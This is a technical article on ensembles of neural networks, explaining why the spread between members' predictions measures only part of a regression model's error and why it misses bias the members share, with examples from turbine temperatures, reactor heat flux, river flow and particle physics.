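# Ensemble disagreement as an uncertainty signal in safety-critical regression

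## How an ensemble of neural networks produces an uncertainty estimate

Regression means predicting a number from other data. A neural network does this by passing its inputs through layers of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come close to known answers. Once trained, a standard network always returns the same number for the same input, with no indication of how far off that number may be. An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, trained for the same task. Each member gives its own number. The mean of these numbers is the prediction, and their standard deviation, here called the spread, is used as a sign of how far to trust it.

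Engineers and scientists rely on that sign in fields where a wrong prediction can do damage. One example is turbine gas temperature, which appears on the pilots' engine display and helps to forecast the engine's remaining useful life. As seals and blades wear, the compressor and turbine must work harder, and the gas runs hotter (Seshadri, Duncan and colleagues, 2020, *Bayesian Assessments of Aeroengine Performance with Transfer Learning*). Another example is critical heat flux, the rate of heat transfer at which boiling water abruptly loses its ability to cool a hot surface. In a nuclear reactor, the consequences can include failure of the fuel cladding and possibly a fuel melt (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*). Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, predict river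 flow for 269 catchments in western Canada from daily precipitation and temperature, using ten long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are designed for sequences.

### What counts as correct

Hardly any of these predictions will exactly equal the true value, so judging whether one is correct requires a tolerance, the largest absolute error at which a prediction counts as correct for the application. The error is the true value minus the ensemble's mean prediction.

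Engine limits show why the tolerance has to come from the application. eCFR's *§ 33.88 Engine overtemperature test*, a rule in the online edition of the US federal regulations, requires an engine to run for 5 minutes at its maximum permissible speed with the gas at least 42 °C above the steady-state limit of its maximum rating. The turbine must still be within serviceable limits afterwards. On a scale like that, an error of 5 °C hardly matters for an engine running 100 °C below its limit, and it matters a great deal for one running 3 °C below. (A tolerance on absolute error also treats high and low predictions alike, which is a simplification. Overestimating the critical heat flux is the dangerous direction, because it makes a reactor look further from trouble than it is.)

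A low average error does not guarantee that predictions stay within a given tolerance. Furlong and colleagues report the share of predictions that miss by more than 10%, in effect a 10% tolerance, for two long-established formulas for critical heat flux, the Biasi and Bowring correlations. Their mean errors are only 6.9% and 6.8%, but 19.7% of the Biasi predictions and 18.7% of the Bowring predictions fall outside the tolerance. The largest single error is 172% for Biasi and 626% for Bowring, even though Bowring has the slightly lower mean error.

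With a tolerance in hand, the question about the spread becomes a question about a probability. Write $y$ for the true value, $\bar{y}$ for the ensemble mean, $s$ for the spread, $\tau$ for the tolerance and $c$ for the threshold below which someone acts on a prediction without further checking. The quantity of interest is then

$$P\left(|y-\bar{y}| \le \tau \;\middle|\; s \le c\right),$$

the probability that the error is within tolerance, given that the spread is below the threshold. Suppose an ensemble makes 1,000 predictions, 600 of them have a spread below the threshold, and 570 of those 600 turn out to be within tolerance. The probability is about 95%. Whether that is impressive depends on the other 400. If 94% of all 1,000 predictions were within tolerance anyway, the spread has added almost nothing.

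### Noise, bias and variance

Errors have several origins, and the spread does not respond to all of them.

Part of any error is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the target that the inputs cannot explain, however much data there is. Turbine gas temperature has a lot of this noise. The displayed temperature is an average over a cross-section of the engine where the gas is hotter in some places than in others, and Seshadri and colleagues note that an engine in flight may carry only one or two rakes of probes to sample it. Two engines in the same condition can therefore give different readings, and a network cannot predict the difference if its inputs do not include the cause.

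Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the true function that links inputs to target. More data or a better model could reduce it. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, distinguish it from noise with a practical test. If a data set is noisy, adding more data improves the model only up to a point, and the uncertainty that remains at that point comes from noise.

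Statisticians cut the same cake in another way. Imagine repeating the whole training procedure thousands of times, each time with a fresh data set of the same size and fresh random settings, and asking every resulting network about one input. The answers scatter, and the variance measures that scatter. The average of the answers may also miss the true function, and that gap is the bias. For a single network the expected squared error splits exactly into three terms:

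$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat{f})^2\right] = \text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

An ensemble is a small-scale version of this thought experiment, with five or twenty networks instead of thousands and usually only one data set. The spread of its predictions estimates the part of the last term that comes from whatever the builder allowed to vary between members. The spread does not include the noise in a new case or the bias, since an error common to all members shifts every prediction by the same amount.

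### How members come to differ

Five copies of one trained network would make identical predictions, so their spread would be zero on every input. The builder must therefore make the networks differ, and how they differ determines which part of the variance the ensemble samples.

| Method | What varies between members | What stays fixed | Training runs for M members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation and data order | Starting weights, order of the training examples | Training data, architecture, training settings | M |
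| Bootstrap resampling | The selection of training examples | Architecture, training settings | M |
| Dropout masks | Which nodes are switched off | Training data, the underlying trained weights | 1 |
| Snapshots | The moment in training at which the weights are saved | Training data, starting weights, architecture | 1 |
| Different architectures | Number and width of layers, type of node | Training data | M |

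Random initialisation works because training a neural network has no single end point. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, a study of networks that predict the energies of and forces on atoms, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain that runs with different starting weights settle on different final weights that fit the training data about equally well. The networks' predictions can then differ where the training data do not constrain them. Furlong and colleagues build their ensemble this way, from 20 networks with seven hidden layers each that are identical except for the random seed. All 20 train on the same data, so if that data set happens to be unrepresentative, it affects every network and the spread of their predictions does not reflect the problem.

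Bootstrap resampling addresses that gap. To train each member, the builder draws N examples at random with replacement from a data set of N, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches 63.2% as N grows. Each member therefore learns from fewer distinct examples than the full data set contains, which may make it less accurate. The method also assumes that the examples are independent. Kurniawan and colleagues warn that successive moments of one simulation are near-duplicates, so leaving one out removes little information when its neighbour stays in, the members come out too similar, and the ensemble may be overconfident. They resample whole atomic configurations rather than single forces, which helps, but not when the configurations come from one continuous run. Daily river flow records present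 the same problem.

A method similar to the bootstrap makes a new random split of the data for each member. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) describes 20 networks that predict droplet diameter, each trained on a new random 80% of the data, with 10% for validation and 10% for testing. On average, two such members share 80% of their training examples, whereas two bootstrap samples share 63% of their distinct examples, so new splits are a weaker source of difference between members. With 20 splits, practically every example helps train at least one member, so no data remain for testing the whole ensemble unless the builder set some aside at the start.

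Dropout needs only one trained network. Each training step turns off a fixed share of the nodes, chosen at random. To form an ensemble, the builder keeps dropout on during prediction and gives each member its own mask, or pattern of switched-off nodes. Kurniawan and colleagues use a dropout ratio of 0.1 on three hidden layers of 128 nodes and observe that a higher ratio makes the members more diverse and the spread larger. The size of a dropout spread, even one quoted in degrees, therefore depends in part on the ratio the builder chose.

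Snapshots also come from a single run. Because training uses small random batches of examples, the weights keep moving after the fit has stopped improving. Kurniawan and colleagues discard the early part of the run, then save the weights every 100 epochs (passes through the training data). How far the weights move depends on the learning rate and batch size, which are again chosen by the builder. All the snapshots share one starting point, so they cannot show how training from a different one would have turned out.

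Using different architectures varies the family of functions that the members can represent, which the other methods leave unchanged. Furlong and colleagues mention differences in architectural settings as one way to obtain distinct predictions, but they searched 1,000 candidate configurations, picked one, and trained all 20 members with it. That choice is understandable because, if some architectures are plainly worse than others, the scatter between their predictions partly reflects the weakness of the poor ones and is a weaker measure of the uncertainty in the best one's predictions.

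Training many separate networks takes a lot of compute, so many builders use shortcuts. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) mentions multihead networks, in which several output layers, or heads, share one body. Only the heads differ, and any mistake in the shared body reaches all of them.

### Mean and spread

Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_M$ be the predictions of the M members for one input. The prediction of the ensemble and its spread are

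$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{y})^2}.$$

The divisor is M − 1 because the deviations are measured from the mean of the M members' predictions, which is closer to those predictions than the mean of an unlimited ensemble would be. Dividing by M would underestimate the variance on average.

Suppose five members predict a turbine gas temperature of 612, 618, 615, 611 and 619 °C. They sum to 3,075, so the mean is 615 °C. The deviations are −3, 3, 0, −4 and 4, their squares add up to 50, and 50 divided by 4 is 12.5. The spread is the square root of 12.5, or 3.54 °C. (With M as the divisor it would be 3.16 °C.)

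This number describes how far a single member typically lies from the members' mean. Dividing it by the square root of five gives the standard error, 1.58 °C, which estimates how much the mean would move if the builder trained five new members in the same way. Neither calculation uses the true temperature, so the spread would be 3.54 °C whether the true temperature was 616 °C or 650 °C.

Some builders divide the spread by the mean to get a coefficient of variation, as *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* does for droplet diameters. This suits quantities with a natural zero, but it can mislead for temperatures because the result depends on the scale. A spread of 3.54 °C is 0.58% of a mean of 615 °C, but 0.40% of the same mean expressed as 888 K.

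Five numbers also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of an infinitely large ensemble runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the computed value, or 2.1 to 10.2 °C in the example. Ten members narrow the range to 0.69–1.83 times the computed value, 20 members to 0.76–1.46, and 100 members to 0.88–1.16. Kurniawan and colleagues train 100 models per ensemble so that the mean and the spread stabilize, but few groups with large networks have the resources to train that many.

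The imprecision matters most when a threshold decides which predictions to accept. Suppose an unlimited ensemble would show a spread of 7 °C for some input, and a rule accepts predictions with a spread below 4 °C. Under the same normal assumption, an ensemble of five members will show a spread below 4 °C by chance in about 14% of cases, and one of 20 members in about 0.3%. The rule will therefore accept some predictions whose spread is low only by chance. These errors do not average out from one prediction to the next, because an ensemble in service keeps the same members. If the five members' predictions happen to be close together in some region of the inputs, they will be close together for every similar case.

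### Members that predict a variance

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the most often cited method in this field. Most later work dates the paper to 2017, when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference. The three DeepMind researchers wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which assign a probability distribution to every weight and are harder to build and slower to train.

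Their main change concerns what each member outputs. An ordinary regression network gives one number, and training minimises the mean squared error. A member of a deep ensemble gives two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the variance can differ from one input $x$ to the next. Squared error cannot train the variance output, so the authors minimise the negative log-likelihood:

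$$\text{NLL} = \ln \sigma(x) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the true value was under the normal distribution that the network predicted, so lower scores are better. A larger predicted variance increases its first term and, whenever the mean is off, reduces its second. If the prediction misses by 6 °C, the score is 6.1 with a predicted standard deviation of 2 °C and 4.0 with one of 20 °C. The lowest possible score for that error is 3.2, which occurs when the predicted standard deviation is also 6 °C. The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

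The ensemble has five members, each trained on the full data set with random starting weights and random data order. This was sufficient in the paper's experiments, and bootstrap resampling made the results worse. The paper also proposes an optional step that adds copies of the training examples, slightly perturbed to raise the loss, but this brought no significant gain on the regression benchmarks.

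To combine the members, the authors treat their five normal distributions as an equal mixture. Its mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(x)-\bar{y}(x)\right)^2}_{\text{between-member variance}}.$$

The second term is the squared spread computed with a divisor of M instead of M − 1, because the formula gives the exact variance of this mixture and does not estimate the variance of a larger one. If each of the five members in the earlier example predicts a standard deviation of 6 °C, the average predicted variance is 36, the between-member variance is 10, and the total is 46. The total standard deviation is therefore 6.8 °C, almost twice the spread alone.

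*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) uses the same sum for gas turbine exhaust and labels the average predicted variance aleatoric and the between-member variance epistemic. These labels are convenient but approximate, because some of the variance labelled aleatoric can be model error. Stirn and colleagues explain why, drawing on earlier work by Seitzer and others. The negative log-likelihood divides each example's gradient with respect to the predicted mean by the predicted variance. Where a network fits badly, it can lower its loss by raising the variance instead of improving the mean. The higher variance then weakens the example's effect on the mean, so the poor fit persists.

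Researchers have since fixed this problem in several ways. Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some influence to poorly fitted examples. Stirn and colleagues go further and train the mean using squared error, while the variance output learns without affecting the layers the two share. They prove that the mean is then as accurate as in a network trained only to predict the mean.

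### The comparison with squared error, and practice since

Many practitioners already trained ensembles on squared error and used the variance of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called this a commonly used heuristic and compared it with their own method. Their best-known benchmark is Boston housing, a small data set of house values, which they split into training and test data in 20 different ways.

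| Trained on Boston housing | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 networks, squared error | 17.28 | 3.09 |
| 10 networks, squared error | 10.61 | 3.10 |
| 1 network predicting mean and variance | 2.55 | 3.17 |
| 5 networks predicting mean and variance | 2.41 | 3.28 |

The networks trained on squared error predicted the values slightly better, if anything, but the size of their stated uncertainty ruined their score. Because the score divides the squared error by the variance, a few cases in which all the members make nearly the same wrong prediction can dominate the average. This probably explains much of the gain from doubling the ensemble, since ten members agree by chance less often than five. On another benchmark, the release years of songs, 80% intervals computed from the variance between five such networks held only 20% of the true values.

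Nearly the whole gap between 17.28 and 2.41 comes from uncertainties that were far too small, and a constant could have corrected this, at least on test data like these. Replacing the squared-error ensemble's spread with the same standard deviation for every prediction, equal to the ensemble's typical error of 3.09, would have given a score of about 2.5. The comparison does not show whether the spread correctly ranks the predictions from most to least reliable. One dataset in the same set of benchmarks is an exception to the gap. It describes a ship's propulsion plant, comes from a simulator and contains little noise. On it, five networks trained on squared error scored −5.68 and five with a variance output scored −5.63, a tie within the margin of error. By this score, the spread alone does well enough when the data contain little noise, because noise is what it fails to capture.

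Builders since then have not all adopted the full 2017 recipe. Most keep its simplest part, training several networks with identical architecture on the full data set from different random seeds, but many leave out the variance output. Gallant and Wilson describe this omission as standard in streamflow prediction, where researchers commonly report the raw spread as the uncertainty. Furlong and colleagues train their 20 networks on squared error and take the standard deviation of the predictions. Farris and colleagues do much the same for the energies of atomic structures and cite the 2017 paper for the method, although their networks output only an energy, with no variance. The name "deep ensemble" is therefore now ambiguous, and readers have to check whether the reported uncertainty includes a noise term. Leaving the term out is easier to defend for atomic energies, which come from a deterministic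 calculation, than for rivers and engines, where the target is a measurement.

The full method is also still in use. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* applies it to turbine exhaust, and the five-member ensemble remains a common baseline for newer methods. For example, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) compares it with dropout and a Gaussian-process method on simulated car aerodynamics.

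Some developers now limit which decisions can be based on the ensemble's spread. *RubricWorld* (2026) concerns the scoring instructions given to language models that grade answers. It trains five seeded networks to predict the effect of an edit to those instructions, then computes the standard deviation of their predictions with the divisor M − 1. The paper describes this value as disagreement among models, "not a calibrated confidence interval", and uses it only to rank and filter candidate edits. An edit takes effect only after it passes a separate test on fresh data.

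## What disagreement measures and which errors it misses

If five members predict nearly the same gas temperature, they may all be close to the truth, or they may all have made the same mistake. The spread cannot distinguish these two cases. Splitting each member's error into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member helps show why.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose a builder kept adding members to an ensemble, all made in the same way from the same data. The mean of their predictions for an input $x$ would settle at some limit $\mu_\infty(x)$. The shared error is the gap between that limit and the true value, $b(x) = y - \mu_\infty(x)$. Member $m$'s individual error is the gap between its own prediction and the limit, $d_m(x) = \mu_\infty(x) - \mu_m(x)$. Together they make up the member's whole error:

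$$y - \mu_m(x) = b(x) + d_m(x).$$

Now subtract one member's prediction from another's:

$$\mu_m(x) - \mu_k(x) = d_k(x) - d_m(x).$$

The shared error, $b(x)$, cancels in this difference. The spread depends only on such differences, so it estimates the typical size of the individual errors, $\sigma$, and is the same whether $b(x)$ is 0 or 25 °C.

Averaging the members works on the same part of the error. The error of the ensemble mean is $b(x)$ plus the average of the individual errors. If the members differ only in independent random seeds, their individual errors are independent too, and positive ones tend to offset negative ones. The expected squared error of the mean is then

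$$b(x)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

With $\sigma$ set to 3.54 °C, the spread of the five temperature predictions, the typical (root-mean-square) error develops as follows.

| Members | Typical error, no shared error | Typical error, shared error of 25 °C | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 °C | 25.05 °C | 3.54 °C |
| 20 | 0.79 °C | 25.01 °C | 3.54 °C |
| 100 | 0.35 °C | 25.00 °C | 3.54 °C |

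The spread overstates the error of the ensemble mean when the members share no error, more so in larger ensembles, and greatly understates it when the shared error is large. With five members, the typical error of the mean would equal the spread only if the shared error were about 3.2 °C. Anyone who reads the spread as the typical error is therefore assuming, usually without noticing, that the shared error is about as large as the scatter between members.

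The choice among the ensemble methods described earlier determines what the members share. The term $b(x)$ includes the effects of anything that stays fixed between members, as well as the noise in $y$ when $y$ is a measurement.

A formula that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, and that *DICE* (2021) restates, describes the effect of common training data. It averages over possible data sets as well as seeds:

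$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\bar{y})^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\text{covariance}.$$

The variance is that of a single member, and the covariance measures how far two members' predictions move together when the data set changes. The formula leaves out noise. If a member's variance is 25 and the covariance between members is 15, the expected squared spread is only the difference, 10. As the ensemble grows, the variance term shrinks to zero and the covariance term approaches 15, so even an unbiased ensemble would keep a typical error of 3.9 °C, the square root of 15.

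### The ambiguity decomposition

The argument so far rests on an imaginary infinite ensemble. An exact version for the members actually in hand comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the variance between members the ambiguity, and their result is now known as the ambiguity decomposition:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-\mu_m)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}} = \underbrace{(y-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{ensemble's squared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

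The proof is short, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives it for weighted averages as well. Each member's error is $(y-\bar{y}) + (\bar{y}-\mu_m)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the two terms on the right of the equation, plus a cross term. The cross term is $2(y-\bar{y})$ times the average of $\bar{y}-\mu_m$, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The proof does not assume that the members are independent, unbiased or normally distributed, so the equation holds for any ensemble on any single input.

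The earlier five predictions, 612, 618, 615, 611 and 619 °C, have a mean of 615 °C. Let the true temperature be 640 °C. The members' errors are 28, 22, 25, 29 and 21 °C, and the average of their squares is 635. The ensemble's squared error is 25², or 625, and the variance with divisor M is 10:

$$635 = 625 + 10.$$

If the true temperature were 616 °C, the same members would give 11 = 1 + 10, with the last term unchanged. (*Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) calls the ambiguity "independent of the target".)

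People often cite the decomposition as a reason to build ensembles, because it guarantees that the squared error of the ensemble mean is no larger than the members' average squared error. In the example, averaging only lowers the squared error from 635 to 625, which reduces the typical error from 25.2 to 25.0 °C.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the equation is the bias-variance decomposition with the average over all possible trained networks replaced by an average over M particular ones, so the ensemble's squared error takes the place of the squared bias. Krogh and Vedelsby could compute the ambiguity on unlabelled data, but they did not use it alone to estimate the ensemble's error. They combined it with cross-validation, which tests networks on labelled examples held back from their training.

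### High and low disagreement are not mirror images

If two members differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one of them is outside it. For example, the members at 611 and 619 °C differ by 8 °C, so at least one is wrong by 4 °C or more, whatever the true temperature is. The ensemble mean could still be right, because the true temperature might be exactly 615 °C, with the members' errors cancelling.

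Low disagreement, by contrast, does not show whether the ensemble mean is accurate. The members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity, but however small the ambiguity is, the equation allows an ensemble error of any size.

Low disagreement can still be evidence of a small shared error if the two tend to occur together. They might, because the networks have to interpolate where training examples are sparse, and the lack of data could both make their predictions differ and pull them all away from the truth. But shared error can also be large because the true function is complicated, and it is much less clear that a complicated function makes the networks disagree.

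Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ensembles in the limit of infinite width, where the outcome of training on squared error has an exact formula. In that limit, the mean prediction depends on both the training inputs and the target values, but the variance between members depends only on the training inputs. Shuffling the target values among the training examples could therefore turn a smooth function into a jagged one that is far harder to predict between the examples, without changing the variance at any input.

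Real networks have finite width, and Kobayashi and colleagues derive correction terms for them, some of which contain the targets. These terms are inversely proportional to the width. So the spread of a practical ensemble can respond to the difficulty of the function, but the theory gives little reason to expect a strong response in wide networks. It gives more reason to hope that spread and shared error rise together where data are sparse than where the function is hard.

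### The incompleteness argument

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) extend these observations into a general criticism of methods meant to measure model uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and Bayesian neural networks. They argue that these methods all omit bias, which is a kind of model uncertainty because more data or a better model could reduce it. They also argue that the methods capture only part of the variance, because each one varies only some of the things that could have turned out differently. They divide model uncertainty into five sources.

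| Source | Meaning | Part of a seed ensemble's spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Gap between the truth and the best function the architecture can represent | No |
| Estimation bias | Gap between that best function and the average trained network | No |
| Data uncertainty | Change in the prediction if the training data had been a different sample | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Change in the prediction with other starting weights or another data order | Yes |
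| Distributional uncertainty | Mismatch between the training data and the cases met in use | Not as such |

Jiménez and colleagues accept that neural networks have little approximation error, because they are flexible enough to approximate almost any function. They are concerned with estimation bias, which arises because training data are finite and because builders restrain the network to stop it fitting noise. Weight decay, early stopping and dropout all make the learned function smoother and less sensitive to chance differences in training, so the variance falls while the bias rises. If a builder tightens these controls too far, the members' predictions will move closer together while becoming less accurate.

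#### A one-dimensional example

Their main illustration has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and a known true function,

$$f(x) = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right),$$

to which they add noise with a standard deviation of $x^2$. To the left of $x = 0.4$ the function swings up and down more than seven times and there is hardly any noise. To the right it declines gently and the noise grows. The training inputs are also thinner on the left, since their average is about 0.7. A good measure of model uncertainty should therefore be high on the left and low on the right.

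Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 nodes and outputs for both a mean and a variance. On the left, the ensemble's mean did not follow the swings of the true function, but the variance between members stayed low. The members had fitted much the same smooth curve, so a user who trusted the low variance would have accepted systematically wrong predictions.

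The noise estimate failed in the opposite way. On the left it was far too high, although the data there contain almost no noise. This is the tendency, described earlier, of a variance output to absorb model error. In expectation the output converges to

$$\hat{\sigma}^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \left(f(x)-\hat{f}(x)\right)^2,$$

the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean.

This second failure can matter less when deciding whether to trust a prediction, because the mislabelled error is still included in the total uncertainty. An ensemble with variance outputs may therefore report a large enough total uncertainty in a region of systematic error, provided that the error also shows up in the residuals on the training data. An ensemble trained on squared error has only the spread, which in this example was low where the systematic error was.

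With 100 training examples, the ensemble's bias averaged 0.147 over the test set and its between-member variance averaged 0.007. The square root of that variance, which is in the same units as the bias, is 0.084, so the average bias was a little under twice the spread. The paper sets the bias beside the variance itself, which misleadingly suggests a twentyfold gap. With 500 examples, the bias was 0.100 and the spread was 0.063. These averages include the easy right-hand region, so they probably understate the gap on the left. Jiménez and colleagues also report that bias was largely uncorrelated with the uncertainty estimates, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to rank predictions.

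#### Measuring the missing variance

To test the second half of the argument, they estimated the full variance, which they could do because the function was artificial and they could generate new data from it. They drew 20 fresh data sets, trained ten networks on each with different seeds, and computed the variance across all 200 networks. With 100 examples per data set, it averaged 0.041, about six times the ensemble's variance.

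The ensemble's omission of data uncertainty cannot explain all of that gap. In the same experiment, seeds account for most of the full variance at almost all inputs, and a seed ensemble should capture that part. Training length may explain some of the difference, since the appendix lists 500 epochs for the 200 reference networks and settings of 50, 250 and 500 for the ensemble.

Jiménez and colleagues got more coherent results on real data, where they predicted the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. They split 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. Adding and subtracting the averages they report gives a full variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 comes from seeds. An ordinary ensemble trained on one per cent of the data had a variance of 0.0083, which is about 64% of the full variance, or 80% of the full standard deviation.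 A bootstrap ensemble, with each member trained on a sample 60% the size of the available data, did no better, with a variance of 0.0082.

On the taxi data, leaving out data uncertainty made the spread about a fifth too small on average. Multiplying the spread by a constant could correct much of this modest shortfall. Bias, however, can exceed the spread by any multiple.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend that users in safety-critical settings treat such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. This is sensible advice for seed ensembles, but it applies to the uncertainty of a single member. When shared error is small, the mean of several members is more accurate than their spread implies. The advice also doesn't hold for every method, since some of the Bayesian networks in the same experiments produced variances many times larger than the full variance.

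### The reply that seeds matter most

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also observe that a seed ensemble captures only the randomness of training, but they judge it much more favorably. They find that the randomness of the data, which the ensemble ignores, contributes less uncertainty than the randomness of training.

Their experiments use classification networks, which output a probability for each category. They measure model uncertainty by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. For each task, they made several reweighted versions of the training data and trained an ensemble on each, which let them split total model uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. They compared the seed part with the estimate from one ordinary ensemble. The last column below is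 calculated from their two ratios and is approximate.

| Task | Data part ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

The ordinary ensemble also ranked the test cases in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. The skin-lesion task had the largest data part, as expected with only 900 training images.

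These shares are close to the 64% from the taxi data, although the tasks and the measure of uncertainty differ. The two groups largely agree on the facts about variance, and Jain and Bates cite the earlier paper's finding that seeds contribute more variance than data as similar to their own. The result is a good reply to the complaint that ensembles capture only part of the variance, because they capture the larger part and rank the cases much as that part would.

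Jain and Bates's proof does not answer the complaint about bias. It shows that their total is correct for large data sets if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly. This assumption, which they acknowledge can be unrealistic for neural networks, makes approximation error zero. Their experiments do not measure bias either, because they compare one estimate of variability with another and never compare the total with the distance to the truth. Such a comparison can miss errors that all members share. In two of the four tasks, skin-lesion and news classification, every member builds on the same pretrained network and so shares any fault in what that network learned, whichever seed or version of the data the member received.

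For the five temperatures, the result concerns whether 3.54 °C fairly estimates how much the predictions could have varied. The spread might be 4.5 °C if the members had also been trained on different data, but the true temperature would still be 25 °C away.

### Bias that averaging does not remove

Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A particle physics study, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2026), shows where adding members stops helping. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a collision in which two gluons produce two photons and another gluon. The squared amplitude determines how likely that outcome is. Calculating it directly is slow but introduces no random noise, so the true value is available for every test case and any error comes from the networks.

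The ensembles in this study are "repulsive", meaning an extra loss term pushes the members' predictions apart. Changing the strength of this repulsion had little effect on the bias, and networks trained separately without it had the same bias. Repulsion changes the members' individual errors but adds no information about the error they share.

Bahl and colleagues then varied the size of the networks, training on about 777,000 examples throughout. Small networks, with one hidden layer of 32 nodes, overestimated 54.6% of the test amplitudes, and their overestimates were much larger in total than their underestimates. The error was worst for the largest amplitudes, where training examples are scarce and the average prediction was up to roughly 100 times too high. The individual members followed the same curve as their mean. Training ten times longer made no significant difference. Networks with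 three hidden layers of 128 nodes, on the other hand, overestimated 50.15% of the amplitudes, almost exactly half, and cut the bias at large amplitudes by up to two orders of magnitude. (The table also compares the small ensemble's mean with a single member and gives identical figures to the last decimal, which is hard to credit for two different predictors. The curves for the separate members are better evidence.)

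The paper illustrates why the choice of network matters so much with a simple example. Only one straight line fits two data points, so a straight-line model has zero statistical uncertainty, while infinitely many parabolas fit the same points. An ensemble of straight lines would therefore agree perfectly even if the true relationship were a curve.

The clearest measurement of the effect of ensemble size comes from Bahl and colleagues, who increased the number of networks, $M$, to 128 and plotted the average relative error. The error fell as the ensemble grew, then levelled off at about 0.005%. A constant plus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ described the curve well. The second term reflects the networks' individual errors averaging out, and the constant is the remaining bias, much as the derivation predicts.

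An error floor of 0.005% would be harmless in most engineering applications, and negligible for critical heat flux with a tolerance of 10%. The small networks, however, shared an error many times the true value in a region with few training examples. Adding members would not have helped in either case, but using a larger network did.

In language models, ensemble disagreement may also capture a larger fraction of the total error as networks grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate that disagreement shrinks more slowly with model size than the error the models share. Their estimate depends on an uncertain figure for the loss that no model could avoid, and it may not apply to models of engines or rivers, where networks are small and data are limited. Even if disagreement captures more of the error on average, it does not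 reveal the shared error in any one prediction.

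## How the signal is checked against actual errors

The spread doesn't show errors that all the members share, so builders have to look for those errors in test cases with known true values. They can check whether larger errors come with larger spreads (ranking), whether the spread matches the size of the errors in the same units (size), and how often a prediction with a low spread misses by more than the tolerance (accepted predictions). An ensemble can pass one of these checks and fail another.

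The table lists ten invented predictions of turbine gas temperature from a five-member ensemble, sorted from lowest spread to highest. These predictions illustrate all the formulas, with a tolerance of 10 °C. The check on size uses the last column.

| Case | Predicted (°C) | True (°C) | Error (°C) | Spread (°C) | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 578 | 577 | −1 | 2 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 571 | 567 | −4 | 3 | −1.22 |
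| 3 | 612 | 623 | +11 | 4 | +2.51 |
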